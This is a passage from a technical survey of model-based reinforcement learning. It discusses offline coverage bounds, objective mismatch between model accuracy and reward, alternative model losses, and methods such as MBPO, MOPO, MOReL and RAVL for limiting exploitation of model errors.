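The factor √C appears because the mean squared error over the policy's visits can be at most C times the mean squared error over the log. At γ = 0.99 and δ_log = 0.0001, the bound is 0.99 if the log matches the policy's visits (C = 1) and 9.9 if C = 100. Jiang and Xie show that δ_log shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, if the developer fits the model by maximum likelihood and the candidate models include the true transitions. More data from the same logging policy therefore reduces δ_log but leaves C unchanged. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, then for any log, some policy has a C of at least A^H, where A is the number of actions.

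The assumption about the candidates is strong because it covers the whole behaviour of the environment. Coverage is no longer enough if we instead estimate the value function directly, even though this seems to require weaker assumptions. Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that learning efficiently from a log requires either restrictive coverage conditions or stronger assumptions about the candidate functions than ordinary prediction problems need. In particular, Jiang and Xie report that accurately estimating J(π) can take an impractical amount of data even if C is bounded and the true value function is among the candidates.

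Choosing a good policy can require less coverage than evaluating every policy, provided the algorithm penalises policies that the log covers poorly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues that, in problems with S states, about S H² C/ε² samples are enough to come within ε of the best return if C is finite for the optimal policy. Even if the log misses the optimal policy, it can still lead to an improvement on the logging policy if it covers another good one, because the guarantee that Jiang and Xie describe compares the chosen policy with any policy that the log covers. The survey's claim that no algorithm can guarantee an improvement when C is infinite is true in the worst case but too pessimistic for many logs.

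### When one wrong entry makes a model useless

An almost perfect simulator may not make up for a poor log, as Jiang's grid with a missing gate showed. The proof behind that example uses an even simpler problem. The agent chooses one of A actions, each of which leads to its own state. Every state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, except for one, where the probability is 0.5 + ε. The simulator uses 0.5 for all of them. Its only error is a difference of ε in one state, but it contains no information about which action is best. Finding that action takes a number of real trials proportional to A/ε², as it would without a simulator. With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, this is on the order of 100,000 trials.

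The optimism condition described earlier avoids this problem by ruling out simulators that underestimate the best return. If it holds and total reward is at most 1, the number of real episodes Jiang's algorithm needs to correct the simulator grows roughly as H⁴/ε³ times the square of the number of wrong entries, and does not depend on the number of states or actions.

Developers often cannot edit a simulator's transitions. A second algorithm handles this case by ending the simulated episode whenever it reaches an entry that has proved wrong. This lowers H⁴ to H² but can rule out good routes. For instance, a simulator might correctly include the gate but wrongly move the agent straight from it to the reward. Ending the episode at the gate would then block the only way through.

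Both algorithms use the simulator to decide what to try next, and Jiang proved that this is essential. Even under the optimism condition, data collected without consulting the simulator may be of little help. The argument goes as follows:

1. For each pair of actions, imagine a simulator in which those two pay with probability 0.5 + ε and all others with 0.5. If the pair includes the truly best action, this simulator is optimistic and wrong about only one action.
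2. Suppose a small log were enough to find the better action of the pair. The log does not depend on the simulator, so the same log would work for every pair.
3. A number of independent logs proportional to log A would then make all the comparisons reliable, and together they would identify the best action.
4. The total number of trials would grow only with log A, which contradicts the known requirement of A/ε².

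An agent that can act would try the two actions the simulator recommends, but a small log of trials spread over 1,000 actions will contain few trials of either.

### Whether long horizons need more data

Longer horizons make evaluation from a log much harder, but they may not have the same effect when an agent learns by acting, because it chooses which data to collect. In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal asked how the number of episodes needed to find a good policy depends on the horizon H. For a fair comparison with bandits, they limited the total reward of an episode to 1, so that the return does not grow with the episode's length. In a contextual bandit with S contexts and A actions, coming within ε of the best policy takes about SA/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that an MDP with S states needs H times as many.

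*Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) disproved the conjecture with an algorithm whose data requirement grows only with powers of log H. The algorithm evaluates a large but finite set of policies and reuses data among them. For each state and action, it keeps a list of the next states and rewards observed so far. To simulate a new policy, it takes the next unused entry at each step from the list for the current state and action. The resulting trajectory has the same distribution as a real one, as long as no list runs out. If a list is likely to run out, the agent runs the policy in the real environment and adds the new data. This cannot happen too often, because each such policy visits some state and action much more than the earlier policies did.

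In exchange, the 2020 bound of Wang and colleagues grows much faster with the other quantities, requiring roughly S⁵A⁴/ε³ episodes, and the algorithm is too slow for practical use. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, removed most of these drawbacks with an efficient algorithm that plans in an estimated model and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Over K episodes, its total loss compared with the best policy is at most √(SAK) + S²A, up to logarithmic factors, so it needs about SA/ε² + S²A/ε episodes. The first term in the loss is the best possible rate for a contextual bandit, and the second matters little once ε is well below 1/S. With 100 states, 10 actions and ε = 0.01, each term in the episode count is 10 million, while the bound of Wang and colleagues is 10^20. Later work removed the remaining logarithm of H or extended the result to models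 fitted by maximum likelihood.

The horizon-free results are consistent with a return gap that grows with the square of the horizon. The simulation lemma bounds the return gap that a given model error can cause. The horizon-free results concern how many episodes the agent needs, and longer episodes contain more data for reducing that error.

The machine that breaks 1% of the time shows how the two effects can balance. To predict its return at γ = 0.99 with a standard error of 1% of the maximum, we must estimate the breakdown probability with a standard error of 0.0004. This takes about 62,000 running steps, or about 620 runs to breakdown. If the machine instead breaks 0.1% of the time and γ = 0.999, the effective horizon is ten times as long. The estimated probability then needs a standard error of 0.00004, which takes about 620,000 steps. But each run also lasts ten times as long, so the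 number of runs is still about 620.

More generally, if the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/4, however long the episode is. This limits how much the randomness of individual transitions can affect the return in total, and Zhang and colleagues base their proof on controlling the sum of the variances from these transitions. A worst-case bound, by contrast, has to allow for errors that push the return in the same direction at every step.

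The results apply to problems with finitely many states and the same transition probabilities at every step. Zhang and colleagues note that if these probabilities can change from step to step, the loss necessarily grows by a factor of √H. The results also require that the agent choose its own actions. Such an agent can find out whether 20 high-speed steps burn out the machine by running a single job, whereas a logging policy that picks speeds at random would need about a million jobs on average to produce the same evidence.

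## Experiments on whether a more accurate model leads to better decisions

Developers usually judge a learned model by how well it predicts the next state in recorded data. Experiments with trained models show how a model can do well on this test and still lead to poor decisions.

### Feeding a model its own predictions

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) studied a version of the shooting game in which the bullseyes move back and forth across the targets. The model's only input is the current image, so it cannot predict which way a bullseye in the middle of its target will move next, but it can predict everything else perfectly. This defect seems minor, since a hit anywhere on a target still earns 10.

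Talvitie rolled out the model with the lowest possible one-step error. The second image in the rollout had errors in the bullseyes that never occur in the real game. Because the training data contained no such images, the next prediction had more errors, and the one after that had more still. Within a few steps the targets tended to vanish, which made the model useless for deciding when to fire.

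Other models of the same kind make exactly the same errors on real images but recover afterwards, because they predict something sensible even from a garbled image. One-step error therefore cannot distinguish them from the useless model. Talvitie's method trains models to recover. The model and the game run side by side with the same actions, as in the method for fitting rewards, but here the model learns to predict the game's next image from its own prediction of the current one. With moving bullseyes, agents using this method learned to play well, while agents with conventionally trained models failed. Both kinds of agent kept collecting new data with their latest policies, so outdated data does not explain the failure. With fixed bullseyes, where a perfect model was available, conventional training did better.

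Training a model on its own simulated states can mislead it when the environment is random. Suppose a tossed coin lands heads in the real world and tails in the simulation, and then stays as it fell. A perfect model that starts from tails will predict tails, but the training counts this as an error because the real coin shows heads. Talvitie's guarantee therefore covers only deterministic environments. Training on badly garbled images also caused trouble, because if the targets have vanished from the simulated image but not from the real one, the model learns that targets can appear from nowhere. When the same model was used for every step of the rollout, performance collapsed as the training rollouts grew longer. Using a separate model for each step prevented this.

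*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* reports a more recent comparison of two language-model predictors in text environments. The recursive predictor forecasts one step at a time and feeds each forecast back in. The direct predictor reads the history and all the future actions, then forecasts the final result in a single call. Both start from the same language model and learn from the same trajectories. In one environment, a simulated company called CEO-Bench, the recursive predictor scored higher at one step (92.5 to 89.0 out of 100) and lower at ten steps (70.3 to 74.8). No forecast has been fed back at one step, so the difference there probably arises because the direct predictor has to learn every horizon at once. In a set of text adventure games, the recursive predictor forecast the player's score more accurately up to ten steps and less accurately at 15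 and 20.

Like the direct predictor, the paper's own design makes one call, but it writes a short list of changes to the company's state for each action. Ordinary code then applies the changes. With matched training, this design beat its recursive counterpart by 2.3 points on average, and by 3.1 points after both had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

To follow a single error over time, the researchers added to the starting state a false claim that the company was losing an extra $5,000 a week, then measured how many points each predictor lost.

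| Predictor | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | Average, 1–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 8.0 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| List of changes, initial training | 6.1 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| List of changes, full training | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

An irrelevant false fact made almost no difference to any of the models. The false cash loss kept damaging the recursive forecasts, but the damage varied between 8.0 and 13.6 points without growing steadily, and at six steps it was almost back to its one-step level. This is evidence that recursion preserves an error, but not that it multiplies one. The table overstates the effect of recursion, because the fully trained model had extra training rewards that the recursive model lacked, and the fully trained model was already less affected at one step, before any feedback could occur.

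A further test on CEO-Bench is more relevant to decisions. The researchers continued the same company's history in three ways, including aggressive growth and cost cutting, and checked whether the forecast for each set of actions was closer to the outcome of those actions than to the other outcomes. The fully trained list-of-changes model did better than a forecaster that did not know which actions had been taken. The recursive and direct predictors that worked from the raw history did worse than that forecaster, although their average scores over all horizons were above 80. An agent choosing between growth and cost cutting needs to know how the outcomes differ, and a predictor can score well without predicting that difference correctly. The researchers did not test whether an agent planning with any of these models would run the company better.

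### Likelihood and reward

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the relation between accuracy and reward and gave the problem its name. A developer fits the model by maximising

Σ log P̂(s′|s,a)

over the recorded transitions. The agent then uses the model to maximise expected reward, which does not appear in this formula. "Objective mismatch" is the difference between the two aims.

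"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" tested this on two standard simulated tasks, training 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for making a two-legged "half cheetah" run. Each model was scored by the log-likelihood it gave to recorded transitions and by the average reward an agent earned over ten trials when planning with it. The transitions came from expert trajectories, from the agents' own learning, or from the whole range of states and actions. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward when the data came from experts. The relation weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and over the whole space there was no clear trend.

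We would expect this from the world-first form of the return gap, which counts a model's errors only where the policy goes. Likelihood over the whole space mostly measures accuracy in places that a good agent never visits. Lambert and colleagues add that the correlation would be perfect if the usual assumptions of model-based learning fully held. This claim is too strong, because small errors guarantee a small gap, but a model with large errors can also have a small gap, and many different models can lead to the same good policy.

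When the cart-pole models learned from data covering the whole space, the agent's reward peaked and then declined with further training, even though the models' error on held-out transitions was still slowly falling after 500 passes through the data. Choosing the model with the lowest held-out error would therefore have led to worse control than choosing an earlier one.

In another experiment, Lambert and colleagues took a good cart-pole model and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that lowered the agent's reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that a model can be accurate by the usual measure and still be bad for control. It does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the search was designed to find one.

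Their remedy is to give more weight to transitions that matter for the task. They multiply the loss on each transition by

c · exp(−d\*)

where c is a constant and d\* is the distance from the transition to the nearest point on an expert's trajectory. On the cart-pole task this helped when training data were scarce, but with larger datasets the results became more variable. Restricting the data to points very close to the expert's path made the agent worse, because the model then knew too little about what happens after a small deviation. The method also requires a good trajectory in advance, which is usually what the agent is trying to find.

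Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found 46 papers that propose solutions to objective mismatch. They describe the evidence on accuracy as mixed, citing work in which further gains in accuracy improve performance less and less. A model of a complex environment may keep some error even with infinite data, because it cannot represent the environment exactly, and they give this as one reason that greater accuracy may not bring more reward. The training loss then determines where the remaining errors fall, and the proposed solutions differ in where they try to put them.

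### Counting only the errors that change the value

The identity for the return gap suggests training a model on the quantity that the identity contains. Jiang describes the value-aware loss of Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski, which for a state s and action a is essentially

max over V in 𝒱 of | Σ P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) − Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) |

Here 𝒱 is a set of candidate value functions, used because the true value function is unknown. The loss is zero if the model predicts the correct average value of the next state under every candidate, even if its other predictions are wrong.

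The earlier model that treats every jam of the machine as a burn-out misplaces 0.005 of the probability if half of the breakdowns are jams. A second model estimates the chance of a breakdown as 0.8% instead of 1%, which misplaces only 0.002, so it is better by total variation. But if 𝒱 contains only the true value function, where a running machine is worth 50.25, the first model has a value-aware loss of zero and the second has a loss of 0.002 × 50.25, or about 0.1.

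The loss is the total variation distance if 𝒱 contains every function with values between 0 and 1, and the Wasserstein distance if 𝒱 contains every function that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. As with value equivalence, fewer of the model's errors count toward the loss when the set is narrower, but the set must still cover the policies that the agent will consider later.

There is little evidence here that the loss works well in practice. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) tested the loss and a value-weighted likelihood, similar to Lambert and colleagues' remedy, on a simulated manipulation task, DClawScrewFixed. Both performed poorly, but this was one task, in a paper proposing a rival method.

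### Predicting only the rewards

Another way to avoid modelling irrelevant details is to train the model only on the rewards it predicts. People often call this the MuZero loss, after the game-playing system. In Jiang's simplified version, training starts from each recorded state s_h and rolls the model forward with the recorded actions. With ŝ_h = s_h, the loss is

Σ over h, Σ over t ≥ h, of (r_t − R(ŝ_t, a_t))²

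where r_t is the recorded reward and R gives the reward for the simulated state. The loss never compares ŝ_t with the real state.

Error in predicting the recorded rewards is an appealing measure partly because every model has to predict the same quantities. Many models first compress each image into a short internal description and then predict the next description. If training also determines how images are compressed, it can lower the loss by discarding whatever is hard to predict. It cannot lower the reward error this way, because the recorded rewards are the same for every model.

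Jiang shows that a wrong model can nonetheless have a lower loss than the correct one, even with unlimited data. In a two-step example, the real environment first moves the agent to state A or state C with equal probability, whatever action it takes. The agent then goes left or right. Going left gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, while going right gives 0 in A and 1 in C. The wrong model always moves the agent to a state B, where both actions give a reward of 0.5.

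1. The data come from random actions, so the recorded final reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. The true model draws A or C independently of what really happened. It draws the wrong state half the time, and its reward is then off by 1, so its average squared error is 0.5.
3. The wrong model always predicts 0.5, which is always off by 0.5. Its average squared error is 0.25, so the loss prefers it.

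An agent that looks at its state can get a reward of 1 every time, but the wrong model predicts 0.5 for every policy. An agent using that model would therefore accept a guaranteed 0.7 instead of playing, and get 0.3 less than it could have. As in Talvitie's coin example, the problem arises because training compares two independent random outcomes. Using the model's average predicted reward instead of a random draw would only tie the two models at 0.25.

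In a deterministic environment, the true model minimises the loss, but finding it can take an enormous amount of data. Jiang's example has H steps and two actions, left and right. The real environment has only one state at each step, and the reward depends only on the last action, with left giving 1 and right giving 0. In the wrong model, the state records every action so far. The rewards are the same, except that going right at every step gives 100.

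The two models predict different rewards only after H consecutive moves to the right. With random actions and 20 steps, this happens in about one in a million trajectories. Until it does, both models have the same loss, and an agent that plans with the wrong model will go right at every step, for a predicted return of 100 and a true return of 0. Unlike the log for the machine that might burn out after 20 high-speed steps, this log contains the information needed to rule out the wrong model. It covers every real state and action well, and the recorded next states immediately show that the wrong model is false. Maximum likelihood training would therefore rule it out, but the MuZero loss doesn't use those states.

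Both examples are worst cases, and Jiang does not conclude that the loss fails in general. Later work cited in the note found that the loss may be justified for linear systems with Gaussian noise. MuZero's success is also evidence that the loss can work, at least in games with deterministic rules.

### One objective for the model and the policy

Eysenbach and colleagues train the model and the policy to maximise the same quantity. Inside the model, they replace the reward r, which must be positive, with

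r̃ = (1−γ) log r(s,a) + log [P(s′|s,a) / P̂(s′|s,a)] − (1−γ) log(1−γ)

They prove that, for any model and any policy,

log J(π) ≥ expected sum of γ^t r̃ in the model

so a policy that scores well on the right-hand side is guaranteed to do well in reality. The ratio in the formula penalises transitions that are more likely in the model than in the world. If the model gives a transition a probability of 0.9 and the true probability is 0.1, using it costs log 9, or about 2.2. At γ = 0.99, doubling the real reward at one step adds only 0.007, so the policy has little to gain from exploiting such an error.

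The true probability P of a transition is unknown, so a classifier is trained to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones. If C is the classifier's probability that a transition is real, C/(1−C) estimates the ratio of P to the model's probability. The guarantee holds exactly only if the classifier is as good as possible.

In a random environment, the model that maximises this objective is inaccurate by design, because it makes trajectories with high returns more likely than they are. On a 10-by-10 grid where random noise pushed the agent in all directions equally, the learned model's noise pushed it toward the goal, and the agent solved the task faster than one that learned from a perfect model. The modified reward makes it safe to use such an optimistic model, in which the original reward would overestimate the return.

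On another grid, the model had to make the same prediction for all nine cells in each 3-by-3 block, which made it wrong near obstacles. With the classifier term, the agent avoided those areas and reached the goal, but without it the agent tried to walk through a wall.

The results on robot tasks are harder to interpret. The classifier term discouraged the agent from exploring, so the practical version removes it from the policy's reward and uses the classifier only to train the model, which means the guarantee no longer applies. This version did about as well as a leading likelihood-based method on three locomotion tasks and better on four manipulation tasks, but it beat a model-free method on only two of those four. On a pushing task, the learned model predicted that the puck would move toward the robot's arm before the arm touched it. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that such errors make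 exploration easier. This is plausible but needs a separate test, because the policy's reward no longer penalises these errors.

### Training a model on its worst errors

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* starts from the largest return gap that any policy could expose. The ideal model would solve

min over P̂, max over π, of | J(π) − Ĵ(π) |

Finding the worst policy for every candidate model is too expensive. The paper replaces the policy with a critic D, a function that scores transitions, and solves

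min over P̂, max over D, of the average over the data of [ E D(s,a,s′) − E D(s,a,ŝ′) ]

where s′ is a real next state and ŝ′ a simulated one. If D may be any function within fixed bounds, the maximum is proportional to the total variation distance. If D must be smooth, it is the Wasserstein distance. The critic has thus taken the place of the value functions in the value-aware loss, but nothing ties it to the task's rewards. The paper acknowledges that the model may then spend effort on errors that no useful policy would exploit.

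To bring policies back in, the method chooses what data to collect next. It trains a separate policy in the real environment whose only reward is the model's one-step error. This policy seeks out the places where the model is most wrong, and the developer adds the resulting transitions to the data. The paper proves that

max over π of | J(π) − Ĵ(π) | ≤ γ L E

where E is the largest discounted total of one-step errors that any policy can collect and L limits how fast the model's value function changes with the state. The paper calls the search for errors "formally dual" to the search for the worst policy, but the theorem is only an upper bound. A policy could collect a great deal of error from jams that the model treats as burn-outs without creating any return gap.

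The researchers tested the method in five simulated control environments, starting from data that under-represented difficult regions such as ground contacts and joint limits. In those regions, its prediction error was lower than a conventional model's by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On a pendulum, its error in the difficult regions was 0.081, compared with 0.178 for the conventional model, but its average error over all states was higher, at 0.076 compared with 0.055. However, the new method collected more data where it was needed, while the conventional model learned only from the initial data.

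They then trained new policies entirely inside the finished simulators and measured their real returns on four tasks. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible return on all four, while those trained in the baseline simulators failed on three. Both methods had a million real steps for building the simulator, which makes this a fairer test of the whole procedure. But the methods differed in how they collected data as well as in their loss. The baseline's data came from a reward-seeking policy, which soon stops visiting low-reward states, while a new policy starting from scratch in the simulator will pass through many of them. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment how much the critic's loss contributed.

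### Turning many steps back into one

An agent that only needs to know which option will end better can try to predict that directly. One application is agents that write machine-learning programs. These agents draft many programs, run them and improve the best, but a single run can take hours. To save time, some agents ask a language model to reason about how two programs would run and predict which would score higher. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* instead trains a "World Reward Model" on the results of past runs. Given the task, a report on the data and both programs, the model outputs the probability that each would score higher, without predicting anything about the run itself. In contextual bandit terms, the task is the context, the program is the action and the test score is the reward.

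For the direct predictor, the loss has the same bound of 2ε as in a bandit, where ε is the largest error in a program's expected score. For a simulator that predicts a run of H stages, the loss is at most twice the bound given earlier for tasks with a single reward at the end. With ε_sim for the largest transition error per stage and ε_eval for the largest error in scoring the final state, this is

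2 (min{1, H ε_sim} + ε_eval)

The direct bound has no factor of H, but its ε is the error in predicting the result of the entire run, which may well be larger for longer runs. The bounds do not establish that ε is smaller than H ε_sim + ε_eval.

The paper also proves that a prediction computed from the task and the code cannot contain evidence that was in neither. Simulation therefore cannot beat the best possible direct predictor. It might still beat an actual one, because reasoning through the steps can help a limited model use the information it has. The paper acknowledges this possibility and treats it as an empirical question.

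A small example shows how likelihood can lead to the wrong choice every time. Program 1 succeeds with probability 0.8 and program 2 with probability 0.3. Each run also writes ten irrelevant bits to its log, which are 1 with probability 0.1 for program 1 and 0.9 for program 2. The model is so limited that it must use a single probability for all eleven bits of a program's output. Maximum likelihood sets it to the average:

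program 1: (0.8 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 ≈ 0.16

program 2: (0.3 + 10 × 0.9) / 11 ≈ 0.85

The model therefore always chooses program 2 and loses 0.5 on average. It would choose correctly if it were fitted to the success bit alone. One irrelevant bit is enough to reverse the choice, since the averages are then 0.45 and 0.60. The error occurs because the model uses a single probability for both the success bit and the other bits, and a model with separate probabilities would not make it. Real models are far more flexible, but a real log also contains thousands of words about progress for every score.

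The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 9 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of programs with known test scores. They tested the resulting model, ForeCritic, on 12,438 other pairs from the same 26 tasks. It picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% before this training. General-purpose language models scored between 53% and 62%. The best, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 61.5% on the larger collection from which the test pairs came. Newer models may do better.

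Many of the test programs had also appeared in training, in other pairs. On the 501 pairs in which both programs were new, ForeCritic's accuracy was 71.5%. On a small set of programs for ten tasks from another source, ForeCritic was right in 70.3% of 182 judgements and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 63.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These results are strong evidence for training on real outcomes, but weaker evidence against simulation, because the general-purpose judges were not trained on the 5,000 pairs. A fair test would train a simulator on the logs of the same runs and compare its choices with ForeCritic's. The paper notes that it does not compare training signals at matched scale.

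Using ForeCritic in three programming agents cut the average time per task by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5. The average score stayed within 0.01 of the original for two agents and rose from 0.527 to 0.607 for the third. A similar selector that was right on only 56% of pairs lowered the average score for all three. These average scores are hard to interpret because each agent ran only once per task and a lower score is better on three of the ten tasks.

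ForeCritic was trained only to predict which of two programs will have the better test score. If the user also cares about memory or running time, a simulator of the whole run could in principle predict those too, but ForeCritic would need new labels and more training. Choosing the program that is more likely to win also doesn't always maximize the expected return. In the paper's example, one program always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second program is more likely to win, but its expected score is only 0.31.

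The agent's overall search still has many steps. In two of the three agents, ForeCritic replaces every run until the final submission, and its judgements determine which program the agent tries to improve next. An early wrong judgement therefore changes which programs the agent writes later. The 2ε bound does not include this effect because it covers only a single choice between given programs.

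## Experiments on optimising a policy inside a flawed model

An agent that optimises inside a learned model keeps the policy with the highest predicted return. A policy can score highly there because it is good or because the model overrates it. The return gap of the chosen policy π̂ is therefore always at least as large as the gap of the truly best policy π*:

Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − J(π*)

The reasoning is the same as in Ben-Haim's proof about the optimizer's curse. For the workshop choosing between the machine and the safe job, the two gaps are 49.75 and 0.

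Bandits obey the same inequality, but an agent in an MDP can exploit a single error far more. Suppose a model overrates the reward by 0.5 in a situation that makes up 1% of the log. In a bandit, this situation might be a type of visitor for whom the model overrates one headline. The site can show these visitors that headline every time, but they remain 1% of visitors, so the error adds at most 0.005 to the gap. In an MDP, the situation is a state. If the agent can go there at once and stay, the error adds 0.5 at every step, for a discounted total of 50 at γ = 0.99.

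Researchers call this model exploitation. Errors in the predicted transitions can cause it as well. If a model has a gap in a wall that is actually solid, an ordinary policy may rarely go near the gap, but a policy optimised in the model will use it whenever it shortens the route.

### Short rollouts from real states

One remedy is to give the policy too little time to reach the model's errors. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced the standard method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO):

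1. Fit a model to all the real transitions recorded so far.
2. Pick recorded states at random and simulate a few steps from each with the current policy.
3. Train the policy and a value function on a mixture of real and simulated transitions.
4. Run the policy in the real environment, add the new transitions to the record, and repeat.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated transitions often outnumber real ones by 5 to 20 times once the model is reliable enough. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the recorded real data determines where the model is accurate and also supplies the starting states, so rollouts begin where the model has training data. The current policy chooses the simulated actions, so the simulated data is more relevant to that policy than old real data.

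MBPO needed less real data than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free ones. It also worked on tasks with horizons so long that other model-based methods failed. Janner and colleagues proved a guarantee that the true return improves in every round, but the guarantee is so pessimistic that following it would mean always choosing real data over simulated data. To justify the simulated rollouts, they had to add a measurement of how well the model generalises.

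The fourth step also limits exploitation, because the next model can correct the mistakes that a real run exposes. An agent with only a fixed log cannot take this step.

### A penalty for uncertainty

For the fixed-log problem, known as offline reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues changed the rewards inside the model. Their method, MOPO, starts from the model-first form of the identity. With known rewards, we can write it as

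J(π) = Σ d̂(s,a) [r(s,a) − γ G(s,a)]

G contains the unknown value function V, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, |G(s,a)| is at most δ(s,a)/(1−γ), as in the simulation lemma. Here δ(s,a) is the transition error for that state and action. Let u(s,a) be an estimate of this error that is never too low. Then

J(π) ≥ Σ d̂(s,a) [r(s,a) − λ u(s,a)], with λ = γ/(1−γ)

The right-hand side is the return of π in the model with λu subtracted from every reward. It no longer contains V, so the agent can compute it from rollouts and choose the policy that maximises it.

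How good is the policy that the agent chooses this way? Let U(π) be the total uncertainty that a policy meets in the model, which is the sum of d̂(s,a)u(s,a). The chosen policy's true return is at least its penalised return. That in turn is at least the penalised return of any other policy π, which is Ĵ(π) − λU(π). Since Ĵ(π) can fall short of J(π) by at most λU(π), the chosen policy's true return is at least

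J(π) − 2λU(π)

for every policy π. The agent therefore does nearly as well as any good policy that stays where the model is accurate. The logging policy usually stays there, so the agent should do at least about as well as the policy that produced the log.

For the machine, λ is 99 at γ = 0.99. If u is 0.01, the exact amount of probability that the model misplaces, the penalty is 0.99 per step. This leaves 0.01 of each reward of 1, so the machine's penalised return is 1 instead of 100. The safe job involves no uncertainty and keeps its return of 60, so the agent now correctly chooses it. If the safe job's reward were only 0.3 per step, its return would be 30. The agent would still choose it over the machine, and would get about 20 less than the machine's true return of 50.25.

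In both cases, the guarantee ensures only that the agent does no worse than the safe job. The penalty is too large because it is based on a loss of 100 per breakdown, the largest possible value, when a running machine is worth 50.25. The exact penalty, γG, is 0.4975 per step, which would reduce the predicted return to 50.25 and lead to the right choice in both cases.

Finding u is harder. The workshop has a log of 30 steps without a breakdown and does not know that the true breakdown probability is 0.01. If it fitted 100 counting models to random resamples of this log, they would all estimate the probability as zero. A penalty based on their disagreement would also be zero, and the agent would still choose the machine. A standard 95% upper confidence limit from this log is 0.095, which gives a penalty of 9.4 per step and rules out the machine whatever the safe job pays. To justify u = 0.01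 with the same confidence, the workshop would need about 299 steps without a breakdown.

In practice, MOPO trains an ensemble of neural networks that each predict a mean and a standard deviation for the next state. It uses the largest predicted standard deviation as u, and the developer chooses λ. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, so the theorem motivates the algorithm they tested but does not apply to it.

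Kidambi and colleagues proposed a stricter method, MOReL, at about the same time. When the models in its ensemble disagree by more than a threshold, the simulated trajectory ends with a large penalty. Yu and colleagues argue that MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. Ni and colleagues point out that MOReL has the advantage of never relying on a learned value estimate in an uncertain region, because a trajectory that enters one gets a fixed low value. This allowed MOReL to use rollouts of up to 500 steps, while MOPO typically uses one to five.

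### The first benchmark results

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots. The datasets cover three bodies (a half cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker) and four kinds of logging policy. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. Averaged over six training runs per dataset, MOPO scored higher than MBPO, which has no penalty, on 11 of the 12. Across all the datasets, MOPO's mean score was 36.7 and MBPO's was 23.5. MOPO did poorly on logs from a single half-trained policy, scoring 17.8 on the walker log of this kind, where a model-free method scored 81.3. Yu and colleagues suggest that the actions in such logs vary too little to train a good model.

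These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In the more recent comparison by Ni and colleagues, MOPO averages 70.3 across the 12 datasets and the best method averages 83.6.

Two further tasks required behaviour that was not in the logged data. In one, the log showed a cheetah running, and the new reward was for jumping while running. The best logged episode would have earned 1,809 under this reward. MOPO earned 4,017, MBPO 2,971 and the best model-free method 1,070. In the other task, the log showed a four-legged "ant" running straight ahead, and the new reward was for running at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO earned 2,531, slightly more than the best logged episode (2,312), but MBPO earned 14. MOPO's penalty evidently prevented a failure on this second task. Yu and colleagues attributed such failures to the policy exploiting the model's errors, but later work questioned that explanation.

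### Agents that fail in a perfect model

If model errors cause the failures, an agent should do better with a more accurate model and best with a perfect one. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the benchmark's simulator and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO and its successors become zero. The table shows mean scores over three datasets for MOBILE, the strongest of these methods at the time, and for their own method, RAVL.

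| Body | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail" with perfect dynamics, which is true of the walker but not of the half cheetah. The result applies only to methods with short rollouts, so it may not extend to MOReL.

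Their explanation concerns what happens at the end of a short rollout. The agent learns the value of an action from the update

Q(s,a) ← r + γ Q(s′,π(s′))

where Q(s,a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s. Each update changes the estimate at s and relies on the estimate at s′. Suppose the log covers positions 0 to 10 in a corridor, the agent can move one position per step, and rollouts last five steps. Position 15 can then occur only as the last state of a rollout. The agent uses its value in updates but never updates it, so the value remains whatever the network happens to produce. If this is 1,000, then at γ = 0.99 the updates pass a value of about 951 back to position 10, and the policy learns to head for position 15. Sims and colleagues call such positions edge-of-reach states.

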